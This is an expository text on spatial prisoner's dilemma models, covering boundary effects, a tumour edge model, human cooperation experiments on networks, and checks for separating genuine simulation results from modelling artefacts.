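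Few studies compare open and periodic boundaries directly. For this game, the clearest comparison is in *The geometrical pattern of the evolution of cooperation*. Soares and Martinez ran each condition 1,000 times on 200 × 200 lattices, with eight neighbours per player, deterministic imitation and 60% cooperators at the start. They tested T = 1.65 without self-interaction and T = 1.95 with it, both inside the range where cooperators and defectors coexist. The share of cooperators settled at 0.299 and 0.318 respectively, and they conclude that the boundaries "do not affect the results".

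This is good evidence for large lattices in the coexistence range, but the test could hardly have found a large effect because only 2% of the players were at an edge. A count of the links gives 158,802 games per generation on the open lattice and 160,000 on the torus, a difference of 0.7%. The difference is 6L − 2 games. Soares and Martinez's formula gives 2L + 2, which is too low, but they are right that the difference grows only in proportion to L. They did not compare the boundaries on small lattices or close to a threshold, where a few surviving clusters can decide the outcome.

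Alfaro and Sanjuán's main experiment helps explain why the average can stay the same. They started two populations that differed in one player and counted how many players later had different strategies in the two. For T between 1.8 and 2, the difference spread through the whole lattice, in a time proportional to L, until the two patterns matched no better than random patterns with the same number of cooperators. But the share of cooperators remained the same in both populations. A wall could likewise change where the cooperators are without changing how many there are.

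### Tumour cells at an edge

Some boundaries are part of the system under study. Kaznatcheev, Scott and Basanta (2013), in *Edge effects in game theoretic dynamics of spatially structured tumours*, modelled tumour cells pressed against a fixed surface such as a blood vessel or the capsule of an organ. They assumed that a cell in the bulk of the tumour has eight neighbours and a cell against the fixed surface has five.

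Their game has invasive cells, which can move, and stationary cells, which only grow. Two cells meet at a place with resources worth b. If one is invasive and the other stationary, the invasive cell moves away at a cost c and finds resources elsewhere. If both are invasive, one of them, picked at random, moves. If both are stationary, they share the resources.

| Payoff to the cell on the left | Partner is invasive | Partner is stationary |
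|---|---|---|
| Invasive | b − c/2 | b − c |
| Stationary | b | b/2 |

The invasive cells are the cooperators in this game because they bear a cost that leaves more for the other cell. In a well-mixed population, they persist only if c/b is below 1/2.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues corrected the payoffs for local interaction using Ohtsuki and Nowak's approximation for death-birth updating and weak selection. The invasive type then survives if

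c/b < (k + 1)/(2k + 1)

Invasive cells die out when c/b exceeds 0.529 in the bulk, where each cell has eight neighbours, or 0.545 at the surface, where each has five. At c/b = 0.53, they therefore persist only at the surface, where they make up about 8% of cells. A biopsy taken only from the bulk could miss them.

That example lies in a narrow window between the two limits. Their formula for the share of invasive cells gives a fuller picture:

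| c/b | Bulk (8 neighbours) | Surface (5 neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 48% | 59% |
| 0.53 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

The surface favours invasive cells over a wide range of costs, but their survival depends on it only when c/b is between 0.529 and 0.545.

A more serious problem with applying the approximation at an edge is that it assumes every player has the same number of neighbours. Using k = 5 for the surface treats the surface cells as a separate population in which every cell has five neighbours. On a square lattice, however, three of a surface cell's five neighbours are in the next layer, and they also compete to fill its place when it dies. If the bulk contains only stationary cells, their offspring keep arriving at the surface. The 8% figure is therefore probably too high, and we would need to simulate the surface and bulk together to tell whether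 any invasive cells survive at c/b = 0.53.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues also present a tissue sample from a prostate cancer that had spread to bone. A protein associated with cell movement was more common in cancer cells lying against the bone than in those further away. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the bone could also affect the cells chemically, so the sample does not show that the number of neighbours caused it.

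### Patterns that meet themselves

Wrap-around is easy to see in Conway's Game of Life, a lattice model without payoffs in which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. On an open lattice, a small pattern called the glider moves diagonally until it hits an edge, where it breaks up or turns into something else. On an otherwise empty torus, it circles forever, so the boundary alone can keep a population moving permanently.

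The choice of boundary can affect measurements. *A Two-Player Game of Life* compares open and periodic boundaries in a version of the Game of Life where two players' cells compete, on lattices from 10 × 10 to 1,000 × 1,000. The final density of living cells was about 5% higher with periodic boundaries, and circling gliders made it harder to detect when a run had settled. For the original Game of Life, Blok and Bergersen (1997) found in *Effect of boundary conditions on scaling in the "game of Life"* that periodic boundaries forced a levelling-off that open boundaries did not produce at similar scales. They argue that such differences had led to apparently contradictory results about the model.

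Cooperation models have a version of this problem in the four-player cycle. Three steps clockwise lead to the same player as one step anticlockwise, so the two rivals for an empty place always share both neighbours. On a long line, two such rivals share only the neighbour between them, and each has another neighbour on its far side. Wrapping a line of four into a ring merges these two outer neighbours into one player, and then no benefit, however large, can favour cooperation.

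## What experiments with people say about the assumptions

A model's cooperation threshold is relevant to people only to the extent that they copy one another as the model assumes. Several groups have tested such copying rules by replacing the simulated players with people. In a typical experiment, a computer assigns each participant to a place on a ring, lattice or other network. In each round, all participants decide at the same time whether to cooperate, and each participant's choice applies to all of their neighbours. They then see their neighbours' choices and usually their neighbours' earnings. The experimenters pay participants according to their total payoff. Many experiments include a control treatment that gives everybody new neighbours in each round, so that lasting clusters cannot form.

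### A test of b/c > k

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) designed two experiments around the rule that cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds k. They arranged participants in rings and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three people on either side.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high, with no significant trend, when neighbours were fixed, but declined when they were shuffled. In the second half of the session, it was significantly lower with shuffled neighbours than on the fixed ring (p = 0.039).

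For the second experiment, the experimenters recruited 1,163 people online and combined b/c values of 2, 4 and 6 with k values of 2, 4 and 6. Each combination had four sessions of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three treatments with b/c above k, but kept falling in the other six. It also declined when the experimenters shuffled the neighbours, even with b/c above k.

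Rand and colleagues also measured the average share of cooperators' neighbours who cooperated, minus the same share for defectors. This difference is r in the pair-approximation derivation. It was significantly above zero only when b/c exceeded k, so cooperation was stable in the treatments where cooperators clustered.

The result is good evidence that a high benefit and few neighbours help people to cooperate. It locates the threshold less precisely, because the experiment tested only three values of b/c. The finite-population formulas give these thresholds for a ring of 24:

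| Neighbours (k) | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 17.8 |

Death-birth updating predicts that cooperation will succeed in the same three treatments as the simple rule does, but for k = 4 and b/c = 6 the margin is small, and it disappears in sessions of 20 people or fewer. Imitation updating predicts success only for k = 2 and b/c = 6. The main statistical tests pool the three treatments, so they do not show that cooperation was stable in each one.

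### Experiments in which the network made no difference

Most earlier experiments had found no benefit from a fixed network. Rand and colleagues argue that the payoffs in most of them were too unfavourable. For games that have no benefit-to-cost ratio, they replace b/c with

Q* = (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S)

and require Q* > k. This is the condition σR + S > T + σP in another form, with σ for death-birth updating in a large population.

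Two lattice experiments from 2010 fell short of it. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, placed 400 students in groups of 16 on 4 × 4 tori with b/c = 3. Cooperation started at about 70% and declined, and it did not differ significantly between fixed and shuffled neighbours. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, modelled their experiment on Nowak and May's lattice, with 169 people on a 13 × 13 torus and eight neighbours each. Cooperation started above 50% and settled near the 20% they observed with shuffled neighbours.

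The most serious counterexample is a much larger experiment by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 high-school students on a 25 × 25 torus with four neighbours each, and another 604 on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% over 51 rounds on both networks.

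Whether these payoffs met the condition depends on the update rule. Players earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 otherwise, which is a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 10/7 ≈ 1.43. In a large population where everyone has four neighbours, T must be below 1.67 under death-birth updating and below 1.40 under imitation. The payoffs on the lattice therefore met the condition for death-birth updating but narrowly missed the one for imitation. Neither condition applies to the irregular network.

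Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations. The control treatment is also weak because the same students played it after the main experiment, when they had already learned to expect little cooperation. The experiment is convincing evidence that the two networks produced similar behaviour, but weaker evidence that a fixed network is no better for cooperation than shuffled neighbours.

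Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tried to meet the condition with b/c = 5 on 4 × 4 tori. They expected 45 to 60% cooperation, based on the results of Rand and colleagues, but cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30 and 40%. They conclude that the condition may need revision. However, the threshold of 4 applies to large populations. With 16 players the threshold is 7, so the exact theory did not predict that cooperation would succeed at b/c = 5.

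The table compares the payoffs with the death-birth threshold for each population size:

| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c or Q* | Threshold | Stable cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 13 × 13 torus | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.73 | Only about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | No |
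| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | Yes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Only 30–40% |

Except on the large lattice, the outcomes agree with the predictions of death-birth updating. This does not show that people follow that rule, because other rules could produce the same pattern.

### Estimating how people copy

Traulsen and colleagues estimated the update rule from 5,760 decisions by players with fixed neighbours. At the start, 62% of decisions matched deterministic imitation. To explain the rest, they fitted a model in which players either copy the best-paid neighbour or choose at random. The fit implies that about 76% of choices were random at first and about 30% by the end. Simulations with these values gave almost the same level of cooperation whether neighbours were fixed or shuffled.

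They also fitted the Fermi rule, comparing each player with the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice. They estimated β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. The probability that a player copies this neighbour would therefore be 0.65 if the neighbour earned €0.50 more, and 0.77 if the neighbour earned €1 more.

The selection strength that Traulsen and colleagues measured, β = 1.20, is neither weak nor close to deterministic imitation. Cooperating with four neighbours cost €0.40 per round, which lowers exponential fitness by 38% at this strength. In the simulations that Allen and colleagues used to confirm the weak-selection formula, cooperating lowered fitness by 2.5%. Traulsen and colleagues also caution that weak-selection results may not always apply at the strength they measured.

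Cooperators were also more likely than defectors to switch strategy when their payoff equalled the neighbour's. Separate fits gave probabilities of 0.53 for cooperators and 0.31 for defectors, excluding additional random switching. The standard update rules treat the two strategies alike, and the proof of the structure coefficient, σ, assumes this symmetry. If people are more reluctant to give up defection than cooperation, a single σ no longer determines the threshold.

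Players often switched strategies at random, even when no neighbour had a different strategy to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, though this estimate rests on only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases. Traulsen and colleagues argue that such switching breaks up clusters and so removes the benefit of a network.

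Rand and colleagues suggest that causation may run the other way, with people switching more when the payoffs make cooperation unpromising. In their online experiment, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k, but 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k. They calculate that a mutation rate of 5.1% raises the threshold to 3.35 for k = 2 and 4.99 for k = 4, still below the ratios they used. That calculation uses the lower of two switching rates; in the same treatments, defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 17.4% of the time. Rand and colleagues reply that such switches do not prevent cooperators from clustering.

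The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because the experimenters controlled b/c but not the switching rate. If Rand and colleagues are right, changing b/c also changes the update rule, which the models hold fixed.

### Imitation or a response to neighbours' choices

People who make the same choice as their best-paid neighbour may not be imitating. Defectors usually earn the most, so anyone who defects for any reason appears to be copying them. In the 13 × 13 experiment, more than 70% of decisions matched the best-paid neighbour's choice. Grujić and colleagues then kept each player's recorded sequence of choices but moved the players to random places on the lattice, and found about as many matches. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) applied the same test to the data of Traulsen and colleagues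 and found slightly more imitation than chance would produce. It also found no significant difference between the rules people used with fixed neighbours and with shuffled ones.

The 13 × 13 experiment suggested another rule, which Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, people are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. After defecting, their chance of cooperating stays level or falls slightly as more neighbours cooperate. Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators in the first part of the experiment, and most of the others as pure or frequent defectors. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, where payoff differences did not predict people's next choices. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro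 and colleagues, 2014) reports that this rule fits all three lattice experiments, with no significant evidence for deterministic imitation or pairwise comparison.

Grujić and Lenaerts tested whether seeing neighbours' earnings affects behaviour. Of their 144 participants, 80 saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only their neighbours' choices. Each extra point of payoff difference raised the log-odds of switching by 0.026 when earnings were hidden and by 0.064 when they were visible. Seeing earnings therefore affects behaviour. Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as imitation of successful neighbours, but note that it could also be an emotional response to unequal earnings.

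When earnings were hidden, about two fifths of the apparent response to payoffs remained, presumably because payoffs are correlated with the choices people could see. This makes it harder to estimate β from choices, and the same correlation may account for some of the β that Traulsen and colleagues estimated.

A rule based on choices has different consequences from one based on payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a simple version in which, with payoffs hidden, the probability of cooperating next is

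0.215 + 0.027 × (number of cooperating neighbours) + 0.352 if the player has just cooperated

If x is the share of cooperators and everyone has four neighbours, the average number of cooperating neighbours is 4x, whether cooperators are clustered or scattered. A steady level therefore requires x = 0.215 + 0.110x + 0.352x, which gives x = 0.40. With visible payoffs, the constant is 0.177 and x = 0.33. Both values are close to the observed levels, as expected, because the model was fitted to the same data.

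This calculation does not depend on clustering, b or c. A population that followed this rule would have no threshold in b/c, unless a change in payoffs changed the three coefficients. The calculation leaves out that people respond differently after cooperating than after defecting, and this difference could let clustering have some effect. But *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) models a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and finds the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

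### Another explanation for the same threshold

Rand and colleagues point out that the condition b/c > k would also matter to people who copy nobody but cooperate as long as they do not lose by it. A cooperator pays kc and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so if b exceeds kc, one such neighbour is enough to cover the cost.

Takahashi and Ohtsubo (2025) examined this possibility in a Japanese conference poster, *Success-imitation and satisficing strategies in the networked prisoner's dilemma*. "Satisficing" means keeping a choice that gives an acceptable result. In their simulations with 25 players, satisficing reproduced the results of Rand and colleagues better than imitating the best-paid neighbour did.

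They then ran an online experiment with 111 people in ten sessions, on rings with k = 4. Neither b/c nor the amount of information about neighbours significantly changed the level of cooperation. People who had cooperated and earned a positive payoff were more likely to cooperate again, while what their best-paid neighbour had chosen had no significant effect. This supports satisficing over imitation, but only weakly, because cooperation was much lower than in earlier work. The sessions were also small. On a ring of 11 people, death-birth updating favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds 12, about twice the highest ratio they used, so that rule would not have predicted that cooperation would succeed either.

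The two explanations make different predictions for small groups because the death-birth threshold depends on population size, while the point at which one cooperating neighbour covers the cost does not. With b/c = 5 and k = 4, satisficing could sustain cooperation among 16 people, whereas death-birth updating would require b/c above 7. Cooperation fell under these conditions in Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment, which favours the death-birth prediction. However, payoffs in the experiment were never negative and mutual defection gave 4 points per round, so it is unclear what participants would have regarded as a loss.

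People may also learn from their own results. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) models players who compare their current strategy with an alternative of their own, and argues that copying others is less plausible when people have different partners. The argument applies to most networks, where a neighbour's high payoff may come from people the player never interacts with.

### What tens of rounds can show

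Experiments can measure how a person's next choice depends on the last round and whether cooperation lasts for 15 to 60 rounds, but that can be too short for cooperation to settle. In the 13 × 13 experiment, this took about 25 rounds, as long as the whole experiment of Traulsen and colleagues and longer than the online games of Rand and colleagues. Helbing and Yu, in *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), accordingly limit the finding of Traulsen and colleagues to "experimentally accessible time spans".

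Experiments with people cannot reach fixation, because people who switch at random 5 to 28% of the time will reintroduce a strategy soon after it disappears. Even without such switching, fixation would take too long on a large network. On the 625-player lattice, the ancestries of two neighbours take 624 steps on average to meet under neutral copying, or about 312 revisions per player, but the students played only 51 rounds.

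Experiments also cannot test the weak-selection limit directly. Lower stakes might weaken the influence of payoffs, but the effect of selection would then be even harder to separate from random choices. Detecting it on a 10 × 10 torus took more than 100,000 simulated runs in the earlier example, while Traulsen and colleagues had 15 groups with fixed neighbours. Experiments can instead measure the rule people use, which modellers can then simulate for as long as they need. Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules fitted to the data of Traulsen and colleagues. With the experiment's payoffs, even on lattices much larger than the original, lattice structure raised cooperation only when they used deterministic imitation and removed all random switching.

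## Telling a genuine effect from a modelling artefact

When a simulation and a formula give different thresholds for cooperation, the difference may be a genuine effect or a modelling artefact. An artefact is a result that comes from an assumption the modeller made for convenience rather than one they set out to test.

Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, call an assumption core if the modeller believes it matters for the purpose of the model, and accessory if it is there only to make the model complete. An artefact arises when an accessory assumption causes an important result and the modeller wrongly believes it does not. Their example is a result on a grid of square cells that disappears when the cells are hexagonal. Because the definition requires the mistaken belief, an artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it.

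Artefacts are only one of several unwanted causes of a gap:

| Cause | What is wrong | What removes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The program does not run the model its author had in mind | Correcting the program |
| Sampling error | The simulation has too few runs | More runs |
| Approximation outside its range | The formula assumes something the simulation lacks, such as an infinite population | A better formula, or a simulation closer to the formula's assumptions |
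| Artefact | The program runs as intended, but an accessory assumption causes a result that the author credits to a core one | Changing the accessory assumption |

Running more simulations reduces sampling error, but it only makes a modelling artefact look more certain. Sometimes an impossible value shows that an approximation has been used outside its range. For birth-death updating on a 10 × 10 torus with four neighbours, b = 10, c = 1 and selection strength δ = 0.025, the first-order formula gives a lone cooperator a takeover probability of −0.0036. The probability is negative because selection is too strong for the formula to hold.

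### Core in one study, accessory in another

Whether an assumption is core depends on the question. The wall is core in the tumour model of Kaznatcheev and colleagues because they study what happens to cells pressed against bone or a blood vessel. When a lattice represents no particular place, a wall is as much a modelling convenience as joining the opposite edges.

Whether self-interaction produces an artefact also depends on what each cell of the lattice represents. *Robustness and fragility* quotes a rule of thumb from the biologists Killingback and Doebeli that modellers should leave out self-interaction if each cell holds one individual, but consider including it if each cell holds a whole population with the same strategy. In the second case, the members of a cell do meet one another. Nowak and May's coexistence between T = 1.8 and 2 needs self-interaction, so it might be a fair prediction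 for a lattice of populations but an artefact for a lattice of individuals.

Payoff values can also be incidental modelling choices, such as the 0 for mutual defection in the weak prisoner's dilemma. If mutual defection instead gives a payoff of P in the 1992 model with T = 1.85, a defector facing a straight front of cooperators earns 3T + 6P, counting the game against itself. The cooperators at the front earn 6, so the front stops advancing once P exceeds 0.075. This explains why raising P to 0.1 stopped cooperation from spreading in the simulations in *Robustness and fragility*. A 3 × 3 block of cooperators can survive at higher values of P, because its middle member earns 9. The block disappears when 3T + 6P exceeds 9, or P > 0.575, which matches the limit of about 0.58 that *Robustness and fragility* gives.

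### Seven checks, in order

The checks below start with the cheapest. The first three need no new simulations.

1. Make sure that both sides measure the same threshold, with the same criterion, game, way of combining payoffs and definition of selection strength. If they do not, convert one of them. There may be no gap left.
2. Replace any infinite-population formula with the exact one for the network in the simulation. Whatever part of the gap this removes is an effect of population size that the theory already predicts.
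3. Calculate the standard error of the simulated threshold. If the remaining gap is less than two or three standard errors, there is nothing to explain yet.
4. Repeat the simulation at several values of δ and extrapolate to zero. If the gap closes, the weak-selection formula is right and the gap measures the effect of stronger selection. If it stays open, selection strength is not the cause.
5. Enlarge the network, and swap open and periodic boundaries. Compare each version with its own exact prediction, because the prediction changes as well. A gap that shrinks as the network grows comes from its size or its edges.
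6. Change the update rule and the timing of updates. If the gap appears under only one rule, the result is about that rule, and the author needs a reason to think that the population follows it.
7. Check how the program handles ties and rounding, how long the runs last and how they start. If the gap disappears here, it was a coding error or an artefact of a technical choice.

A gap that survives all seven is probably a real consequence of the core assumptions. But changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In Roca and colleagues' mixed-rule experiment, for example, each copying rule alone led to full defection, but a mixture of the two led to almost full cooperation.

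Modellers also tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them. Galán and colleagues note that papers rarely report these searches, so readers cannot tell how much modellers adjusted a model until it gave the results they expected. Results that match the theory therefore need the same checks as surprising ones.

### A threshold of 4.5 where theory predicts 4

Suppose a death-birth simulation on a 10 × 10 torus, with k = 4, c = 1, δ = 0.025 and averaged payoffs, gives a threshold of b = 4.5, while the simple rule b/c > k predicts 4. Each run starts with one randomly placed cooperator, and the simulated threshold is the value of b at which 1% of runs end in full cooperation. The formula uses the same criterion, so the case passes the first check.

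For the second check, the exact formula for 100 players gives 98/23 = 4.26. Population size accounts for 0.26 of the gap and leaves 0.24.

On an irregular network, this step means solving the coalescence equations. Allen and colleagues solved them for sparse networks of around 1,000 players in 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop, using an approximate method whose error they could make as small as they liked. Wang and colleagues, however, warn that a laptop runs out of memory at around that size.

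The third check requires the rate at which the takeover probability rises with b. From the formula for ρC, this is

δ(N/k − 2)/(2N) = 0.0029 per unit of b

At b = 4.5 the formula therefore predicts that 1.07% of runs end in full cooperation, whereas the simulation found 1%. In 10,000 runs, that is 107 takeovers against 100, and chance alone makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about 10. Dividing the standard error of the probability by 0.0029 converts it into a standard error of the threshold:

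| Runs at one value of b | Standard error of the takeover probability | Standard error of the threshold | Remaining gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 6.9 |

The results from 10,000 runs do not contradict either the simple rule or the exact one, because even the original gap of 0.5 is only 1.4 standard errors. The remaining gap of 0.24 is clearly worth explaining only with the largest sample.

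For a large network, the standard error of the threshold is roughly 2k/(δ√(N × runs)). Halving δ doubles this error, so keeping the same precision requires four times as many runs. In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) ran a million trials at δ = 0.01 for each of five values of b, from 90% to 110% of the predicted threshold, to see where the takeover probability crossed 1/N. On the torus in this example, their design would locate the threshold to within about 0.04.

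### Searching for the cause of the remaining gap

Suppose the gap of 0.24 comes from a million runs. The fourth check relies on a proof by McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, that the first-order formula for the takeover probability has an error of order δ². The error in the threshold is therefore roughly proportional to δ. If selection strength caused the gap, halving δ to 0.0125 should reduce the gap to about 0.12, and doubling δ to 0.05 should increase it to about 0.48.

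Raising δ is the test that needs less computation. With a million runs at each value of δ, extrapolating to zero from δ = 0.025 and 0.0125 gives a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to be conclusive. Using 0.05 and 0.025 instead halves the error to 0.07. Higher-order terms matter more at 0.05, however, so a third value of δ is useful for checking that the points lie on a straight line.

Selection strength is an unlikely explanation here, because the formula agreed closely with Allen and colleagues' simulations at the same δ.

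The fifth check uses a 20 × 20 torus, which has an exact threshold of 4.06. Lowering δ to 0.00625 keeps N × δ the same, so the larger population does not also make selection effectively stronger. A million runs then give a standard error of about 0.065, small enough to detect a gap of 0.24. Forgetting to join the edges of the torus should lower the threshold below 4.26, so no new run is needed to see that this mistake would not explain a threshold of 4.5.

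Formulas from the earlier sections show how small a hidden feature of the program could produce the gap:

| Hidden feature | Amount that raises the threshold from 4.26 to 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Some updates follow the birth-death order | 5% of updates |
| Revising players give some weight to their own fitness | A weight of 0.026 |
| The program stops runs too early and misses takeovers | 6% of takeovers |

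The first two features change who competes with whom, so enlarging the network would not remove their effect. On the 20 × 20 torus, either would still leave the threshold about 0.22 above the exact value. A gap that persists at this size suggests that the update rule is the cause. The third feature does not involve competition, and longer runs would remove its effect.

### Run length and starting state

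Simulations usually stop each run after a fixed number of steps. Allen and colleagues stopped theirs after 400,000 steps and counted the takeovers that had happened by then. Whether that is long enough depends on the network. On a cycle of 100 players, a neutral mutant that takes over needs 166,650 steps on average, and about 4% of takeovers need more than 400,000. Missing those takeovers would raise the measured threshold on the cycle from 2.04 to about 2.1 at δ = 0.025. Takeovers are faster on networks with shortcuts, such as those Allen and colleagues simulated. A simple safeguard is to count unfinished runs separately and report their number.

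On a lattice with open boundaries, as on a path, the neutral takeover probability depends on where the mutant starts. With 10 × 10 players, it is 0.0056 for a mutant in a corner, 0.0083 for one at a side and 0.0111 for one in the interior. If a program always places the mutant in the interior but compares the result with 1/100, its estimate of the threshold will be roughly 0.4 too low.

The starting state can also appear to matter in the long run when it does not. Adding a little random choice to the 1992 model lets it reach any pattern from any other, so its long-run behaviour cannot depend on its starting state. Yet *Robustness and fragility* reports that runs with few initial cooperators tend to move first to near-universal defection, and runs with many to coexistence. Switching from one to the other can take too long to simulate in practice. Galán and colleagues describe a published case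 of the same mistake. Robert Axelrod's 1986 simulation of social norms seemed to depend on its starting conditions, but a later mathematical analysis showed that its long-run behaviour does not.

### Ties and rounding

Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so a program that calculates 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 in standard floating-point arithmetic gets a tiny negative number instead of zero. Galán and colleagues class this as an error if the author meant the program to follow ordinary arithmetic.

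Tiny rounding errors in payoffs are harmless under weak selection, but under deterministic imitation they can determine who copies whom. If a program starts T at 1 and repeatedly adds 0.1, the fifth value in double precision, the usual number format, is 1.4000000000000004. A defector with five cooperating neighbours then earns slightly more than 7 and beats a cooperator who earns exactly 7, although the two should tie. Whole-number payoffs avoid the problem, and payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation and 7 for defecting against a cooperator give the same game as T = 1.4.

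Exact ties still force the programmer to make a choice. On the eight-neighbour lattice without self-interaction, a lone defector among cooperators first grows into a block of nine. At T = 1.4, each defector at a corner of the block earns 7, and so does the best-paid cooperator next to it. What happens next depends on how the program breaks ties:

- If tied players keep their strategy, the block never changes.
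- If ties go to cooperation, the block shrinks to a single defector and grows back, repeating every three steps.
- If the program picks one of the best-paid players at random, as the code in *Robustness and fragility* does, each corner changes with probability one half and the block becomes irregular.

Roca and colleagues found that the long-run level of cooperation at exactly T = 1.4 did not fit the pattern at nearby values. *Robustness and fragility* includes an exercise in which readers compare T = 1.4 with 1.3999 and 1.4001, and notes that using whole-number payoffs can rule out rounding as the cause. Only exact ties distinguish T = 1.4 from values very close to it, so the tie-breaking rule must be responsible.

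Two people can also test for hidden choices by independently writing the program from the same description. Galán and colleagues cite a model of cooperation that David Hales rewrote in one programming language and Bruce Edmonds in another. If two such programs disagree, one contains a mistake or the published description leaves out something that matters.

### Small lattices near a transition

Some errors look stable however often the simulation is repeated at the same size. *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2021) describes one in a public goods game on a square lattice. The return on contributions is too low for cooperators to survive against defectors. A third type, the punisher, contributes nothing but fines defectors, which reduces its own payoff.

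Over a range of punishment costs, the three types replace one another in a cycle: cooperators displace punishers, punishers displace defectors, and defectors displace cooperators. On a large lattice, different regions are at different stages of the cycle, so the overall shares stay steady. On a small one, much of the population goes through the cycle together, so the shares swing.

The swings in the three types' numbers grow as the punishment cost approaches the point where defectors take over, and on a small lattice they can wipe out one type by chance. If cooperators disappear first, the punishers then eliminate the defectors. In a small simulation, raising the punishment cost can therefore appear to make punishers win, even though all three types coexist at that cost on a large enough lattice.

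Lee and colleagues avoided these false outcomes by using lattices of up to 800 players per side. They found that small lattices were reliable far from the transition, but that larger ones were needed as the cost approached it. A lattice size that passes the fifth check at one parameter value may fail at the next, so the check needs repeating near each suspected threshold.

Two-strategy games have the same problem. In Segovia-Martin's simulations for T between 8/5 and 5/3, some runs seem to have lost all their cooperators only because the lattice was small. These extinctions are an artefact of lattice size if the lattice represents a very large population, but a prediction of the model if it represents an isolated population of 10,000.

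### A gap that survives every check

Death-birth and birth-death updating disagree about whether cooperation has a threshold at all. The exact formulas use the same game and criterion for both rules, and they already allow for population size. The disagreement remains on every version of the network in this table:

| Comparison | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a 10 × 10 torus | 4.26 | None |
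| Threshold on a very large torus | 4 | None |
| Threshold on a path of four players | 4 | None |
| Takeover probability on the 10 × 10 torus, b = 10, δ = 0.0025 | 0.0117 | 0.0086 |

The path, which has four players in a line, tests whether opening the boundary closes the gap. For this path, the birth-death formula of Allen and colleagues gives a ratio of −127/51, or about −2.5, which means that no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Sampling error does not explain the gap, since 100,000 runs per rule would separate the two takeover probabilities by more than six standard errors. Lowering δ cannot close the gap either, because the formulas already describe the limit of weak selection.

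The cause, as the section on weak selection explained, is that individuals under birth-death updating compete directly with the neighbours they help.

The gap between the two update rules is therefore a genuine effect, but it can still produce an artefact in a particular study. Comparing the rules can show how local competition affects cooperation. If an author instead picks death-birth updating because it is common and then concludes that networks favour cooperation, that conclusion depends on an update rule the author treated as a detail.

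### Does robustness show that a result is relevant?

None of these checks compares the model with a real population. A result can hold under every rule a modeller tries because all of those rules share the same false assumption, for example that individuals copy successful neighbours. Modellers also choose rules because they are familiar or easy to analyse, so a result that holds under nine rules out of ten does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being true.

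A distinction made by Galán and colleagues supports this objection. They call a model correct if it works as its author intended and valid if it is useful for its purpose, so a correct model may not be valid. They say that artefacts reduce a model's validity only if part of its purpose is to identify causes. A model meant only to predict the level of cooperation could therefore be valid even if its predictions depended on an artefact.

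Robustness checks show which assumption produces a result, and modellers need to know this before they can decide what to measure in the real population. On a large regular network, the threshold b/c > k barely depends on where the first cooperators are or on whether opposite boundaries are joined, but it disappears when individuals compete only with direct neighbours. A biologist who wants to apply the rule should therefore find out whether individuals compete with the ones they help before worrying about the exact shape of the habitat.

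By the same reasoning, a fragile result may still be relevant. Coexistence between T = 1.8 and 2 requires everyone to revise their strategies at the same moment, and it might occur in a population that does so. The author would have to provide evidence of this simultaneous revision, which a more robust result would not require.

The reply is weaker when every rule tested involves copying. In that case, the sixth check should replace copying with a different kind of behaviour, such as the moody conditional cooperation seen in experiments, which can remove the network's effect altogether.
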